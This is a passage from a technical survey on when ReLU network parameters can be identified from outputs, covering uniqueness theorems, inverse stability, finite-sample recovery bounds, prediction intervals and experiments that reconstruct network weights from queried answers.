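### From a region to all inputs

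Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that if two networks of the same architecture satisfy the conditions P on a region Ω and give the same outputs there, their parameters are equivalent. The networks therefore also agree on every input outside Ω.

This can reach a long way. Take the earlier example with two hidden layers,

f(x) = σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂) − 1) + σ(2σ(x₂) − σ(x₁) + 2).

It satisfies P on the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 5, since all four neurons switch and both second-layer boundaries have their corners there. At (1000, 300), far outside the square, it outputs 699. Any other network with the same widths that satisfies P on the square and matches f on it must also output 699 at that point.

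The region has to contain the bends. The earlier functions σ(x + a) − a, with a > 0, all agree on inputs x ≥ 1, but at x = −10 the output is −1 for a = 1, −5 for a = 5, and −10 for a = 20, because in the last case the neuron is still on. Agreement on infinitely many inputs therefore does not determine the output at x = −10.

The extension needs identifiability from Ω. Plain identifiability would not be enough, because its definition already assumes that the networks agree on every input.

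If the premises hold, everything established about the first network also holds for the second, including its error rate and any certificate in exact arithmetic. But the premises are hard to check. An auditor with both sets of weights can test whether each network satisfies P, but could also rescale and sort the neurons and compare the weights directly. An auditor who sees only the second network's outputs can't tell whether it satisfies P, and finitely many queries can't by themselves show that two networks agree throughout a region.

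### Zero error forces recovery

In the corollary on zero error, the other network is a teacher. Let X be a random input and let the label be exactly Y = f_θ(X). A student with parameters θ̃ has the risk

R(θ̃) = E[L(f_θ̃(X), Y)],

where the loss L is never negative and is zero only if its two arguments are equal. Let Ω lie within the support of X, meaning that every ball around a point of Ω has positive probability. If teacher and student have the same architecture, both satisfy P on Ω, and their parameters are not equivalent, then R(θ̃) > 0.

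Since the parameters are not equivalent, the uniqueness theorem implies that the two networks differ at some point of Ω. Both functions are continuous, so they also differ on a small ball around that point. The ball has positive probability and the loss is positive throughout it, so the expected loss is positive.

The corollary shows that a student satisfying P has zero error only if its parameters are equivalent to the teacher's. A user who wants a guarantee about performance needs the converse, that a student with equivalent parameters always has zero error, and this is true without any uniqueness theorem.

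The theorem also gives no lower bound on the risk. Let the teacher be σ(x + 5) − 5 and the student σ(x + 1) − 1. Suppose X is uniform between 1 and 2, except that with probability one in a million it is uniform between −10 and 2. Both networks satisfy P on the interval from −10 to 2, so the risk must be positive, but with squared error it is only about 0.0000084, although the outputs differ by 4 at every input below −5. A test on a few thousand random examples would most likely find no error.

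The condition on the loss excludes the error rate, the most common measure of performance. A classifier usually chooses the class with the largest output, and its error rate is the fraction of choices that are wrong. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every output without changing any choice, but the new parameters are not equivalent to the old ones. A student can therefore reach an error rate of zero without recovering the teacher.

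The condition on the support can also fail for ordinary data. Ω must have an interior, so the inputs have to vary in every direction. If one corner pixel is black in every image, the support is flat in that direction and contains no such Ω.

### When training has a single best answer

So far the student's risk was an average over the whole distribution, but training uses a finite sample. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues point out in their work on local identifiability that if the training inputs identify the teacher, the training loss has a unique minimiser, up to trivial symmetries. The minimum loss is zero because the teacher fits its own labels perfectly.

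A network with one input and one hidden neuron illustrates this. Let the teacher be σ(x + 1) − 1 and the training inputs −10, 1 and 2, with labels −1, 1 and 2. A one-neuron function is flat on one side of its bend and sloped on the other. The three points don't lie on a line, so the bend falls between the outermost two. The flat side can't be on the right, since the line through the first two points rises too slowly to reach 2 at x = 2. So the function is flat at −1 on the left and follows y = x through the other two points. These two pieces meet at x = −1, so the three examples determine the output at every input.

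Every training run that reaches zero loss on these examples therefore ends with the same function. The user can verify that a run has succeeded by checking that its loss is zero.

But training may not reach the best answer, even when that answer is unique. Suppose it starts from σ(x − 20), whose neuron is off at all three inputs. Small changes to its weights don't affect the outputs, so gradient descent can adjust only the output bias. The output settles at the mean label, 2/3, with a total squared error of about 4.67.

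The student's width matters too. With two hidden neurons, a student can compute

2σ(x) − σ(x − 1) − 1,

which gives −1, 1 and 2 at the three inputs and so has zero loss. At x = 0 it outputs −1, whereas the teacher outputs 0. The same sample that identifies the teacher among one-neuron networks fails to do so among two-neuron networks. Even if the sample were the whole line, a two-neuron student could not have unique parameters. It could match the teacher with one neuron and give the other an outgoing weight of zero, which leaves that neuron's incoming weights arbitrary.

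Practitioners often choose networks with many more parameters than the data can determine. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues acknowledge recent work finding that such networks predict better. They suggest that a user might still prefer a network small enough to be identifiable if it performs only slightly worse. This gives a reason to value reproducibility, but they concede that identifiability may come with some loss of accuracy.

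Reducing the variation between runs doesn't require unique parameters. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang et al.) removes the uncertainty that comes from the training procedure by training one auxiliary network on specially labelled data. The method relies on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks. It targets the predictions directly, so it doesn't matter whether two runs arrive at the same weights.

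The premise that a finite sample identifies the teacher is hard to prove for deep networks. In 2023, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues knew of local results of this kind for deep ReLU networks, but no global ones.

### Test sets that determine the network

The same reasoning applies to test data, since the outputs on an identifying list of test inputs determine the whole function. Bona-Pellissier suggests checking test data this way, which amounts to measuring test adequacy. Under this measure, a test set is inadequate if some parameter could change without changing any test output.

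By this measure, a small test set can be adequate when a much larger one is not. For the network σ(x + 1) − 1, a million test inputs above 1 are inadequate because σ(x + 5) − 5 gives the same outputs on all of them, while the three inputs −10, 1 and 2 are adequate.

For larger networks, counting parameters gives a lower limit on the number of test inputs needed. The earlier network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 79,510 parameters. Rescaling accounts for 100 degrees of freedom, which leaves 79,410 to determine. The network outputs 10 numbers for each test input, so at least 7,941 test inputs are necessary, apart from exceptional parameter values. Even that many may not be sufficient, because some neuron may be on for all of them or off for all of them.

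One practical use would be to detect changes to a network. Suppose a developer records a network's exact outputs on an adequate test set and later receives a file that should contain the same network. If a weight has changed in a way that alters the output for any input, at least one output on the test set will differ from the recorded one, which an inadequate test set would not guarantee.

Adequacy in this sense does not depend on whether the outputs are correct. Suppose the right answer is max(x, −1) up to x = 3 and stays at 3 for larger x. The network σ(x + 1) − 1 gives the right answer on all three test inputs, and they determine it completely, but at x = 8 it outputs 8 instead of 3. The test would have ruled out this error only if a one-neuron network had generated the right answers, which is the teacher assumption again.

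A developer who has the weights also doesn't need the test outputs to find the function, because the weights already determine it. In that case, the adequacy of the tests shows only that they have exercised every parameter.

### Features up to order and scale

If two networks have equivalent parameters, their hidden layers carry the same features. More precisely, let u(x) be the output of a hidden layer in one network and ũ(x) that of the corresponding layer in the other. Then

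ũ(x) = PΛu(x)

for every input x, where Λ multiplies each entry by a positive number and P reorders the entries.

Once the architecture is fixed, the function therefore determines whether a neuron is on at a given input, and the ratio of its outputs at two inputs where it is on. It doesn't determine how the outputs of different neurons compare, because a neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. If two neurons output 3 and 1, rescaling the first by 0.1 makes the outputs 0.3 and 1, so which neuron is the most active has no significance.

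Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe recoverable parameters in their abstract as a guarantee that the features can be interpreted, but in the body of the paper they claim only that interpretation is "more meaningful" if the parameters are unique. The weaker claim is right. Uniqueness rules out arbitrary choices such as the earlier one between the always-on neurons p and p′, but it doesn't ensure that a neuron responds to anything a person could describe.

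A uniqueness theorem also compares only networks of the same architecture. The one-layer and two-layer networks that compute the ramp function have different hidden features, and the function is no basis for preferring either set.

A uniqueness theorem does not limit how often a network errs. A feature can be uniquely determined and still be bad for the task, and the network can rely on it at every input.

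### When no teacher generated the data

The teacher assumption can fail because the labels contain noise or because no network of the chosen architecture describes the data even on average.

Noise alone does less damage than one might expect. As Bona-Pellissier explains in the thesis, the input often doesn't determine the label, and the aim is then typically to predict the average label for each input, E[Y | X]. Suppose that Y = f_θ(X) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero at every input. With squared error and one output, the risk splits into two parts:

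R(θ̃) = E[(f_θ̃(X) − f_θ(X))²] + E[ε²].

No student can reduce the second part. The first part is the risk on noise-free labels, so the corollary applies to it. Among parameters satisfying P, the lowest risk is now E[ε²] instead of zero, and only the teacher's parameters and their equivalents reach it.

The finite-sample argument is less robust. If noise changes the three labels from −1, 1 and 2 to −0.9, 1.1 and 2.1, the best student is max(−0.9, x + 0.1). This student is still unique, so successful runs still find the same function, but it is the wrong one. Inverse stability concerns how large such errors can become.

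If no network of the architecture fits, even reproducibility can fail. Suppose that the true relationship is y = |x|, which takes two neurons, and that a one-neuron student trains on the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1, 0 and 1. The lowest total squared error it can reach is 0.5. Both of these functions reach it:

0.5 + 0.5σ(x) and 0.5 + 0.5σ(−x).

At x = 10, the first network outputs 5.5 and the second outputs 0.5, while the correct answer is 10. Two training runs that fit the same data perfectly can therefore disagree by 5 and both be far from the correct answer. Identifiability does not prevent this, because it concerns networks that compute the same function, and these two compute different functions.

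Real data seldom come with evidence that a network of known widths generated them. Without such a teacher network, a uniqueness theorem still supports comparisons between networks. A trained network is the exact teacher of its own outputs, so a copy that matches it on an identifying set matches it everywhere. Results about the adequacy of test inputs and about hidden features also still hold. But the theorem no longer supports statements about the labels, which are the ones that concern performance.

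### Prediction intervals without unique weights

Statisticians encountered unidentifiable weights in the 1990s and found that some guarantees don't require unique weights. Hwang and Ding (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for Artificial Neural Networks*, observed that the usual theory of confidence intervals for parameters fails for neural networks, but that "the problem disappears in prediction". They constructed intervals that contain a new label with a probability that approaches a chosen level as the sample grows, and applied them to forecasting electrical load.

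A prediction depends on the weights only through the network's output. Suppose a network σ(x + b) + c trains on noisy data with inputs x ≥ 1, where its neuron is on. The data can identify only the sum b + c. Even with b and c unknown, the sum is enough to predict the output at x = 3, which is 3 + b + c, but not at x = −10, where the neuron may be off.

Hwang and Ding's result is narrower than the slogan. Weihs and Jastrow (2020) restate its conditions in *Class Prediction by Prediction Intervals for Neural Nets*. The label must equal the output of a network with one hidden layer plus noise of mean zero, so the labels again come from a teacher network, but with noise added. The activation function is the logistic function g(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). No neuron may have zero outgoing weight or only zero incoming weights, and no two neurons may have the same incoming weights and bias, or opposite ones.

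Under these conditions, the only changes that preserve the function are reordering the neurons and flipping a neuron's signs while adjusting the output bias. The second works because g(−t) = 1 − g(t). A network with three hidden neurons therefore has 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent settings, which is why Weihs and Jastrow call such networks "never identifiable". But these changes are the logistic counterpart of trivial symmetries, and the weights are identifiable if one sets them aside, as this field usually does.

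The interval shows why this matters. At a new input x₀ it is

f_θ̂(x₀) ± t·s·√(1 + Jᵀ(nΣ)⁻¹J),

where θ̂ is the least-squares estimate from n examples, s estimates the standard deviation of the noise, and t is a quantile of Student's t-distribution. The vector J holds the derivatives of the output at x₀ with respect to each weight, and Σ is the average of the same derivatives' products over the training inputs. The 1 under the root accounts for the noise in the new label, and the other term for the uncertainty in the fit.

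Reordering or flipping neurons changes J and Σ together and leaves the interval the same. But Σ must be invertible, so every small change to the weights must change the outputs on the training inputs. To guarantee this for large samples, Hwang and Ding require linear independence of the constant function and the functions g(bz + b₀), g′(bz + b₀) and z·g′(bz + b₀) for different b > 0 and b₀. The logistic function meets this condition.

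The ReLU does not. It has no derivative at zero, and everywhere else σ(t) = tσ′(t), so

σ(bz + b₀) = b·zσ′(bz + b₀) + b₀·σ′(bz + b₀),

which is a linear dependence of just the forbidden kind. It reflects the rescaling symmetry. Since rescaling a neuron changes the weights continuously without changing any output, Σ has no inverse. One could fix each neuron's scale first, but a network with continuous hidden symmetries would still have a singular Σ. The theorem as it stands therefore doesn't cover ReLU networks, and its method relies on a form of local identifiability.

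Even with the logistic function, Σ can be so close to singular that the intervals become extremely wide or impossible to compute. Weihs and Jastrow use a generalised inverse instead, which exists for every matrix. In their small example, with 52 observations and three classes, the intervals for class probabilities had an average length of 0.662 with one hidden neuron and 0.002 with two.

These intervals also depend on finding the best fit and on the teacher having the assumed form. Dybowski and Roberts (2001), in *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, point out that training may end in a local minimum or stop too early, and that a network without enough flexibility is biased. An interval that allows only for noise in the labels is too narrow if the network differs from the true average. They also report a comparison by Robert Tibshirani in which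 retraining on resampled data gave more accurate confidence intervals than a formula based on derivatives, partly because retraining captures the variation due to different initial weights.

Conformal inference relies on neither the teacher nor the weights. *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks* (2019) uses it to give intervals with average coverage. The simplest version sets aside 99 examples not used in training, computes the network's absolute error on each, and takes the 95th smallest as the margin around every new prediction. If the new example comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the interval contains the true label with probability at least 95 per cent.

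That guarantee holds for any network, however badly trained and however many hidden symmetries it has, though a poor network gets wide intervals. The probability is an average over inputs and over the choice of the 99 examples, so the intervals may fail much more often for some kinds of input. If all the examples have x ≥ 1, the intervals have no guarantee at x = −10. A guarantee there would require an assumption about the network that generated the labels.

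## Theorems for approximate agreement and finite data

Two networks can have very different parameters and still compute almost the same function, even if both are identifiable. For example, change the weight 2 in the earlier three-neuron network to 2.001:

f(x) = σ(2.001x₂) + σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂).

No subset of the weight vectors now adds up to zero, so the network is identifiable. Reversing the sign of all the incoming weights gives a second network, whose output differs from the first's by the sum of the three expressions inside σ, which is 0.001x₂. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, this difference is at most 0.001, so the two outputs would usually match when rounded to two decimal places. Yet each neuron in the second network is on for the inputs where its counterpart in the first is off.

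### Inverse stability

Small disagreements can also grow outside the region where one compares the networks. Consider the one-neuron networks

100σ(x − 0.9999) and 200σ(x − 0.99995).

Both networks satisfy the conditions P on the interval from 0 to 1, so if they agreed exactly there, they would agree everywhere. Their outputs on that interval differ by at most 0.005, but at x = 2 the first network outputs 100.01 and the second outputs 200.01.

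Ruling out such cases requires inverse stability, which Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, define as follows. Let Θ be a set of allowed parameters, and let s and α be positive numbers. Inverse stability holds on Θ if, for every θ in Θ and every function g that some parameters in Θ compute, there is a θ′ in Θ with

f_θ′ = g and ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ s·‖g − f_θ‖^α.

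Here ‖θ′ − θ‖ is the largest difference between corresponding weights or biases, and ‖g − f_θ‖ is some measure of distance between functions. Because θ′ can be any allowed parameters that compute g, we can rescale and reorder neurons before comparing parameters. We can also use hidden symmetries, so inverse stability in this sense does not imply identifiability.

The opposite direction is easier. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2020) proves that small changes to the parameters cause only small changes to the function on a bounded set of inputs. So if inverse stability held on a small region, nearly equal outputs there would imply nearly equal parameters, which would in turn imply nearly equal outputs on a larger region.

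Some guarantees don't require inverse stability. If a copy's outputs are within 0.01 of the original's throughout a set D_in, and the original's outputs there lie between 0 and 1, then the copy's outputs there lie between −0.01 and 1.01. Inverse stability matters for claims about slopes, individual neurons, or inputs outside D_in.

### A spike that shrinks while its weights grow

Petersen and colleagues also proved that inverse stability fails if the distance between two functions is the largest difference between their outputs. A simple example is

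h_n(x) = n[σ(x) − 2σ(x − 1/n²) + σ(x − 2/n²)].

This function is zero up to x = 0, rises with slope n to a height of 1/n at x = 1/n², falls back to zero at x = 2/n² and stays there. As n grows, h_n approaches the zero function, which a network can compute with all its parameters equal to zero. But a network with three hidden neurons needs ever larger weights to compute h_n. The slope n is a sum of at most three products of an incoming and an outgoing weight, so at least one product must be n/3 or more in absolute value, and one of its two factors must be at least √(n/3) in absolute value. For n = 30,000, the spike is about 0.00003 high, but some weight must be at least 100 in absolute value.

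Petersen and colleagues proved that this happens at every depth, for networks with one output and at least three neurons in the first hidden layer. On any bounded region with nonempty interior, there are networks whose outputs approach zero uniformly while their steepest slopes grow without limit. Any choice of parameters that computes these functions must also grow without limit, because a network with L layers and weights of size at most W has slopes of at most a constant times W^L. The theorem covers every activation function that has bounded slope and is not affine, including the ReLU.

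Limiting the size of the parameters rules out such spikes, and a weak form of stability then follows from uniqueness. Suppose θ is identifiable from a closed, bounded region, and a sequence of networks with bounded parameters approaches f_θ uniformly there. Some subsequence of their parameters converges, and by continuity its limit computes f_θ on the region, so the limit is equivalent to θ. The parameters must therefore approach θ, up to trivial symmetries. This argument also works for deep networks, but it doesn't establish how close the outputs must be to ensure that the parameters are close. For the network with the weight 2.001, an accuracy of 0.001 is not enough.

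### Measuring slopes as well as values

Berner and colleagues restore stability by requiring the slopes of two functions to be close as well as their values. The spike h_n is then no longer close to zero, because its slope is n. For networks without biases, comparing slopes is enough, since all these networks output zero at x = 0.

Some parameters remain unstable even with this stricter distance. A neuron with incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 0 contributes nothing to the output. The function 0.001σ(x₂) is close to zero in both value and slope, but the neuron can compute it only if its incoming weights change direction to (0, 1). Duplicate neurons are unstable for a similar reason. A two-neuron network can compute 2σ(x₁) as σ(x₁) + σ(x₁), but to compute 2σ(x₁) + 0.001σ(x₂), one neuron's incoming weights must change direction. Neurons with opposite weight vectors can be even less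 stable, as in the network with the weight 2.001 and its reversed version. Berner and colleagues scale up a similar pair of networks with three inputs so that their slopes differ by 3 while their parameters differ by at least k, where k can be arbitrarily large.

They exclude these cases with three requirements on a network with one hidden layer and no biases:

- the largest incoming weight of each neuron equals its largest outgoing weight in size
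- no two neurons have incoming weight vectors in the same direction
- the last two incoming weights of every neuron are positive, so no two weight vectors can point in opposite directions.

On this restricted set, they proved inverse stability with s = 4 and α = 1/2. If all slopes of two networks agree to within 0.0001, the second network's function can be realized by parameters within 4 × √0.0001 = 0.04 of the first network's. The square root appears because slopes are products of two weights. For example, removing a neuron whose two weights are both 0.1 changes each weight by 0.1 but the slope by only 0.01.

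The first two requirements don't exclude any functions, because one can rescale neurons and merge duplicates without changing the function, but the third excludes some. To make up for this and for the missing biases, Berner and colleagues append the constants 1 and −1 to every input and add one hidden neuron. The enlarged networks can reproduce every function of the original architecture, biases included. But the theorem then requires the slopes to be close in the two added directions too, which an observer can't check because real inputs never vary in those directions.

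An observer of outputs also has to estimate slopes by comparing the outputs at nearby inputs. With n = 100, the spike h_n has slope 100 but is only 0.0002 wide, so inputs spaced 0.001 apart can all fall outside it.

### What stability implies for training

A training run can get stuck at parameters that no small change improves, even though a small change to the function would reduce the loss. Berner and colleagues give an example with two training inputs, which we can take to be (0, 0.5) with label 0 and (0.5, 0) with label 1. The network has one neuron with incoming weights (−1, 0) and outgoing weight 0, so it outputs zero everywhere and its mean squared error is 0.5. If each weight changes by less than 0.5, the neuron stays off at the second input, so the error can't fall. But the function 0.1σ(x₁ − x₂), which is close to zero in value and slope, outputs 0 and 0.05 at the two inputs and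 reduces the error to about 0.451.

Inverse stability rules this out. If θ is at least as good as all allowed parameters within distance r of it, then f_θ is at least as good as all allowed functions within distance (r/s)^{1/α} of it. With s = 4 and α = 1/2, the second distance is r²/16, which is 0.01 when r = 0.4.

Berner and colleagues derive a stronger result. Given r and ε, every local minimum of radius at least r in a sufficiently wide network has a training loss within ε of the lowest possible. This requires a convex loss, a penalty that keeps the functions within a compact class, and inverse stability with the same s and α for all widths. The result doesn't show that training reaches such a minimum, and it bounds only the training loss, not the error on new data.

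### Every finite set of inputs misses some spike

Finite data create a separate problem, even if the outputs are exact. In September 2026, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, proved that no finite set of inputs can distinguish all ReLU networks. Suppose one queries the eleven inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. The "hat" functions

max(0.02 − |x − 0.55|, 0) and max(0.04 − |x − 0.55|, 0)

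are both zero at all eleven inputs, but at x = 0.55 they output 0.02 and 0.04. Each needs only three hidden neurons, since

max(ε − |x − c|, 0) = σ(x − c + ε) − 2σ(x − c) + σ(x − c − ε).

Any other finite set of inputs also leaves gaps where two different hats fit.

In this theorem, the same inputs must identify every network. A finite set may still identify one particular network, as the inputs −10, 1 and 2 did for σ(x + 1) − 1 among one-neuron networks. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) gives conditions under which a finite sample locally determines the parameters of a particular deep ReLU network.

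For smooth activations such as tanh, one set of inputs can distinguish any two functions that an architecture can compute. Sarangi and colleagues proved that almost any 2q + 1 inputs suffice for analytic networks with q parameters. Two networks together have 2q parameters, and each extra input typically removes one dimension from the set of pairs that differ somewhere but agree on all the inputs so far. After 2q + 1 inputs, no such pair is left. For a tanh network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, 2q + 1 is 159,021. The argument fails for ReLU networks because two of them can differ only by a hat, and an input outside the hat does not distinguish them. Analytic networks cannot differ in this way, because an analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere.

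### A probabilistic substitute

As a substitute for exact identification, Sarangi and colleagues allow disagreement on a small fraction of inputs. Let θ₀ be the parameters of a ReLU network with q parameters, L layers and H hidden neurons. Draw N inputs independently from a fixed distribution, where

N ≥ (6/ε)·[qL·ln(48eL(H + 1)/ε) + ln(2/δ)].

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, every θ that exactly matches the outputs of θ₀ on these inputs differs from θ₀ only on a set of inputs of probability at most ε. The inputs and allowed parameters must come from bounded, closed sets. If no output exceeds B in size, the root-mean-square difference between the two networks is at most 2B√ε.

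The theorem covers deep networks, but the sample size is large. For the ReLU network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, setting ε = δ = 0.01 gives a sample size of about 1.4 billion. If the observer also sees the hidden neurons' outputs, a companion bound reduces this to about 640 million.

Testing a finished copy takes far fewer inputs than the theorem requires, because the theorem also covers copies fitted to the original's answers on the test inputs. If someone fixes the copy, then draws 459 inputs and finds that it agrees exactly with the original on all of them, they can conclude with 99 per cent confidence that the two differ on at most 1 per cent of the distribution, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just below 0.01.

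The proof is a counting argument that doesn't use identifiability. For any fixed list of inputs, the on and off patterns of the neurons divide the parameter space into finitely many pieces, and on each piece the outputs are polynomials in the parameters. As a result, the number of possible patterns of agreement and disagreement grows only like a power of N. The chance that the sample misses a given large disagreement shrinks exponentially, so for large N the sample is unlikely to miss any.

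The theorem therefore constrains the copy's outputs but not its parameters. A neuron that affects the output on less than 1% of inputs could have quite different weights in the copy. Like the earlier average-performance claims, the theorem also allows large errors on rare inputs.

A guarantee for every input would need much more data. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, cite an earlier lower bound for certain classes of functions that ReLU networks approximate well. For these classes, any algorithm that keeps the worst-case error on d-dimensional inputs below ε needs at least on the order of ε^{−d} samples, which is about ten billion when d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

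For deep tanh networks, Grohs and Trödler proved a much stronger result in November 2026. Their theorem covers any closed, bounded set of parameters in which every neuron has some nonzero incoming and outgoing weights and no two neurons in a layer duplicate each other up to sign. For almost any 2q + 1 inputs, there is a constant C such that any two of these networks differ throughout a bounded region by at most C times their largest difference on those inputs. Suppose the true network is in this set and its outputs are measured with errors of up to 0.001. Any other network in the set that fits the measurements to within 0.001 is then within 0.002C of the true one throughout the region.

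The theorem shows that C is finite but doesn't give its size. Grohs and Trödler's earlier work suggests that C can be very large. They studied tanh networks with rounded outputs and found cases in which the worst-case average error falls no faster than m^{−1/p} with m samples, where p depends on how one averages errors. This slow rate can persist until m is exponentially large in the network's depth.

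### Recovering a teacher from random samples

Another line of research bounds the error in the weights themselves, but the teacher networks are shallow. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, consider a teacher without biases,

y = Σ v_i φ(w_iᵀx),

where φ is the activation function. The inputs have d independent standard Gaussian entries, the labels contain no noise, and there are at most d hidden neurons. The weight vectors w_i must be linearly independent, which is also the rank condition in P.

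When the inputs are Gaussian, simple averages give information about the weights. For a single ReLU neuron, y = σ(wᵀx), the average of y·x is exactly w/2. With n samples, the random error in this average is of order √(d/n), so a precision of ε requires about d/ε² samples. With several neurons, the same average gives only ½Σv_iw_i. Zhong and colleagues therefore also average y times higher-degree polynomials in x and use a tensor decomposition to separate the neurons, which gives a starting point for gradient descent. Close enough to the teacher's weights, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single minimum, and for smooth activations each step of gradient descent shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor.

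For smooth activations such as the squared ReLU, max(0, t)², the whole procedure recovers the weights to relative precision ε. The number of samples it needs is proportional to d·log(1/ε), apart from logarithmic factors in d and factors that depend on the teacher. Plain ReLU networks satisfy the conditions for the starting point and for the bowl, but the convergence proof requires a smooth activation, so Zhong and colleagues guarantee only the starting point for them, with a sample size proportional to d/ε². At a precision of 1 per cent, 1/ε² is 10,000 while ln(1/ε) is 4.6. *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layers Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition* (2018) notes that an earlier tensor method needed on the order of d³/ε² samples.

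The factors that depend on the teacher can be large. One of them, λ, is the product of the weight matrix's k singular values divided by the k-th power of the smallest. It equals 1 if the weight vectors are orthogonal and of equal length. For ten neurons whose weight matrix has nine singular values of 2 and one of 1, λ is 2⁹ = 512.

Zhong and colleagues tested the procedure on squared-ReLU teachers with five neurons and 10 to 100 inputs. The number of samples needed to recover the weights to within 1 per cent in all ten trials grew roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. In a separate test with 10 inputs, gradient descent with both layers initialised at random did not converge.

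Recovery is easier without biases, because every neuron is then on for exactly half of all Gaussian inputs. With a bias, a neuron such as σ(x₁ − 5) is on for only about one input in 3.5 million, so a sample of realistic size would probably contain no information about it.

Later results weaken some of the other assumptions but keep the single hidden layer. *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (2018) covers plain ReLU networks and noisy labels, with a sample size linear in d up to a logarithmic factor. Its error bound includes a term that grows with the noise. Fu, Chi and Liang (2018), in *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy*, treat classification, again with Gaussian inputs but with sigmoid activations. They prove that gradient descent ends close to the teacher even when it reuses the same samples at every step, whereas the proof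 of Zhong and colleagues requires fresh ones.

When the teacher architecture is known, these theorems come closer to a performance guarantee than uniqueness alone, because they include an algorithm and a sample size. Zhong and colleagues conclude that if the parameters are recovered, "the generalization performance will also be guaranteed", which is correct as long as the teacher also generates the labels for new data.

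Without a teacher, more data may not even make the parameters settle down. Suppose that inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true relationship jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5. The two-neuron network

n[σ(x − 0.5) − σ(x − 0.5 − 1/n)]

has a mean squared error of 1/(3n). A larger n is always better, but no network reaches zero because its output is continuous, so there is no best network. Petersen and colleagues proved that in such cases the weights of the networks that fit the data best grow without limit as the sample grows.

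### The gap for deep ReLU networks

The closest recovery results for deep networks use smooth activations. According to Stock and Gribonval, Fornasier and co-authors recover networks with two hidden layers from inputs that the algorithm chooses. They estimate second derivatives from differences between outputs and use a heuristic to assign the recovered weights to layers. Their experiments succeeded, and they expect the method to extend to any depth. Grohs and Trödler cite a stable recovery result for deeper smooth networks with successively narrower layers, which recovers "entangled" weights that combine the weights of successive layers. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist, so they are not useful for recovery.

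In 2021, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues listed many theorems on inverse stability and stable recovery for shallow networks, but noted that there were none yet for deep ReLU networks. As of late 2026, no published theorem appears to give full stable recovery for deep ReLU networks, which would require an explicit bound on the parameter error from finitely many approximate outputs. Sarangi and colleagues proved a theorem for deep ReLU networks, but it bounds only how often the networks' outputs differ.

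Grillo and Montúfar proved a result somewhat closer to stability. In nearly every architecture, the functional dimension (the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the function) equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Some networks in these architectures therefore have no direction of change, apart from rescaling, that leaves the function the same to first order. Near such a network, small enough parameter changes other than rescaling alter the function in proportion to their size, but the theorem doesn't establish how small the changes must be or how large their effects are.

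Berner and colleagues identify a difficulty specific to deep networks. A neuron may output zero on half of its inputs, and later layers then get no information from it about where in that half an input lies. Their proof for one hidden layer works with sums of neurons, and extending it would require understanding how this loss of information builds up when layers are composed.

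## Experiments that reconstruct a network from its answers

Although stable recovery remains unproved for deep ReLU networks, researchers have reconstructed some of these networks. They take a network whose weights they know, give a program only the network's outputs on inputs that the program chooses, and compare the weights it returns with the real ones. A successful run is a constructive test of identifiability because it finds the parameters, up to trivial symmetries, from finitely many rounded outputs, but it doesn't prove that no other parameters fit those outputs. A failed run proves even less, because the outputs may contain information that the method doesn't use.

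### Reading weights from bends

All these methods start from points where the function bends. If only one neuron switches at such a point, the function is affine on each side, and the difference between the two slopes comes from that neuron alone. In the earlier one-neuron network 3σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 4) + 5, this difference is (3, 6). It gives the incoming weights (1, 2) up to scale, and the position of the bend gives the bias.

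If the network has several outputs, each repeats this information. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, show that the change of slope is then a matrix crᵀ. For a first-layer neuron, r is proportional to its incoming weights, and c contains the neuron's effect on each output. If the neuron above also fed a second output with weight −2, the matrix would have the rows (3, 6) and (−2, −4), which are multiples of (1, 2). Combining the rows averages out some of the rounding error, but it can't determine the sign of the weights, because (−c)(−r)ᵀ is the same matrix.

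The sign determines on which side the neuron is off. In a network with a single neuron, the output is flat on that side. In a larger network, other neurons usually stay on, so neither side is flat. An off neuron still blocks changes in its input, so the output tends to respond more strongly on the side where the neuron is on.

Once the first layer is known, one can remove it and repeat the procedure on the remaining layers, as in the uniqueness proof of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues.

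A single bend rarely reveals all the weights of a deeper neuron. One second-layer neuron in the earlier two-input example computes

σ(2σ(x₂) − σ(x₁) + 2).

The neuron switches at (4, 1), where the slope changes by −1 in x₁ and by 2 in x₂, so both weights can be recovered. It also switches at (2, −1), but σ(x₂) is zero there, so the slope changes only in x₁ and the behavior near that point doesn't depend on the weight 2. A reconstruction therefore has to combine bends from several regions, because only the weights from neurons active in a region can be recovered there.

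### Reconstructions from 2020 to 2024

Rolnick and Kording (2020), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned their uniqueness argument into an algorithm and tested it on trained and untrained networks. The algorithm did not need the architecture as input, because the number of complete hyperplanes among the bends gives the width of the first layer. The theory covered networks of any depth, but in the experiments they recovered only the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

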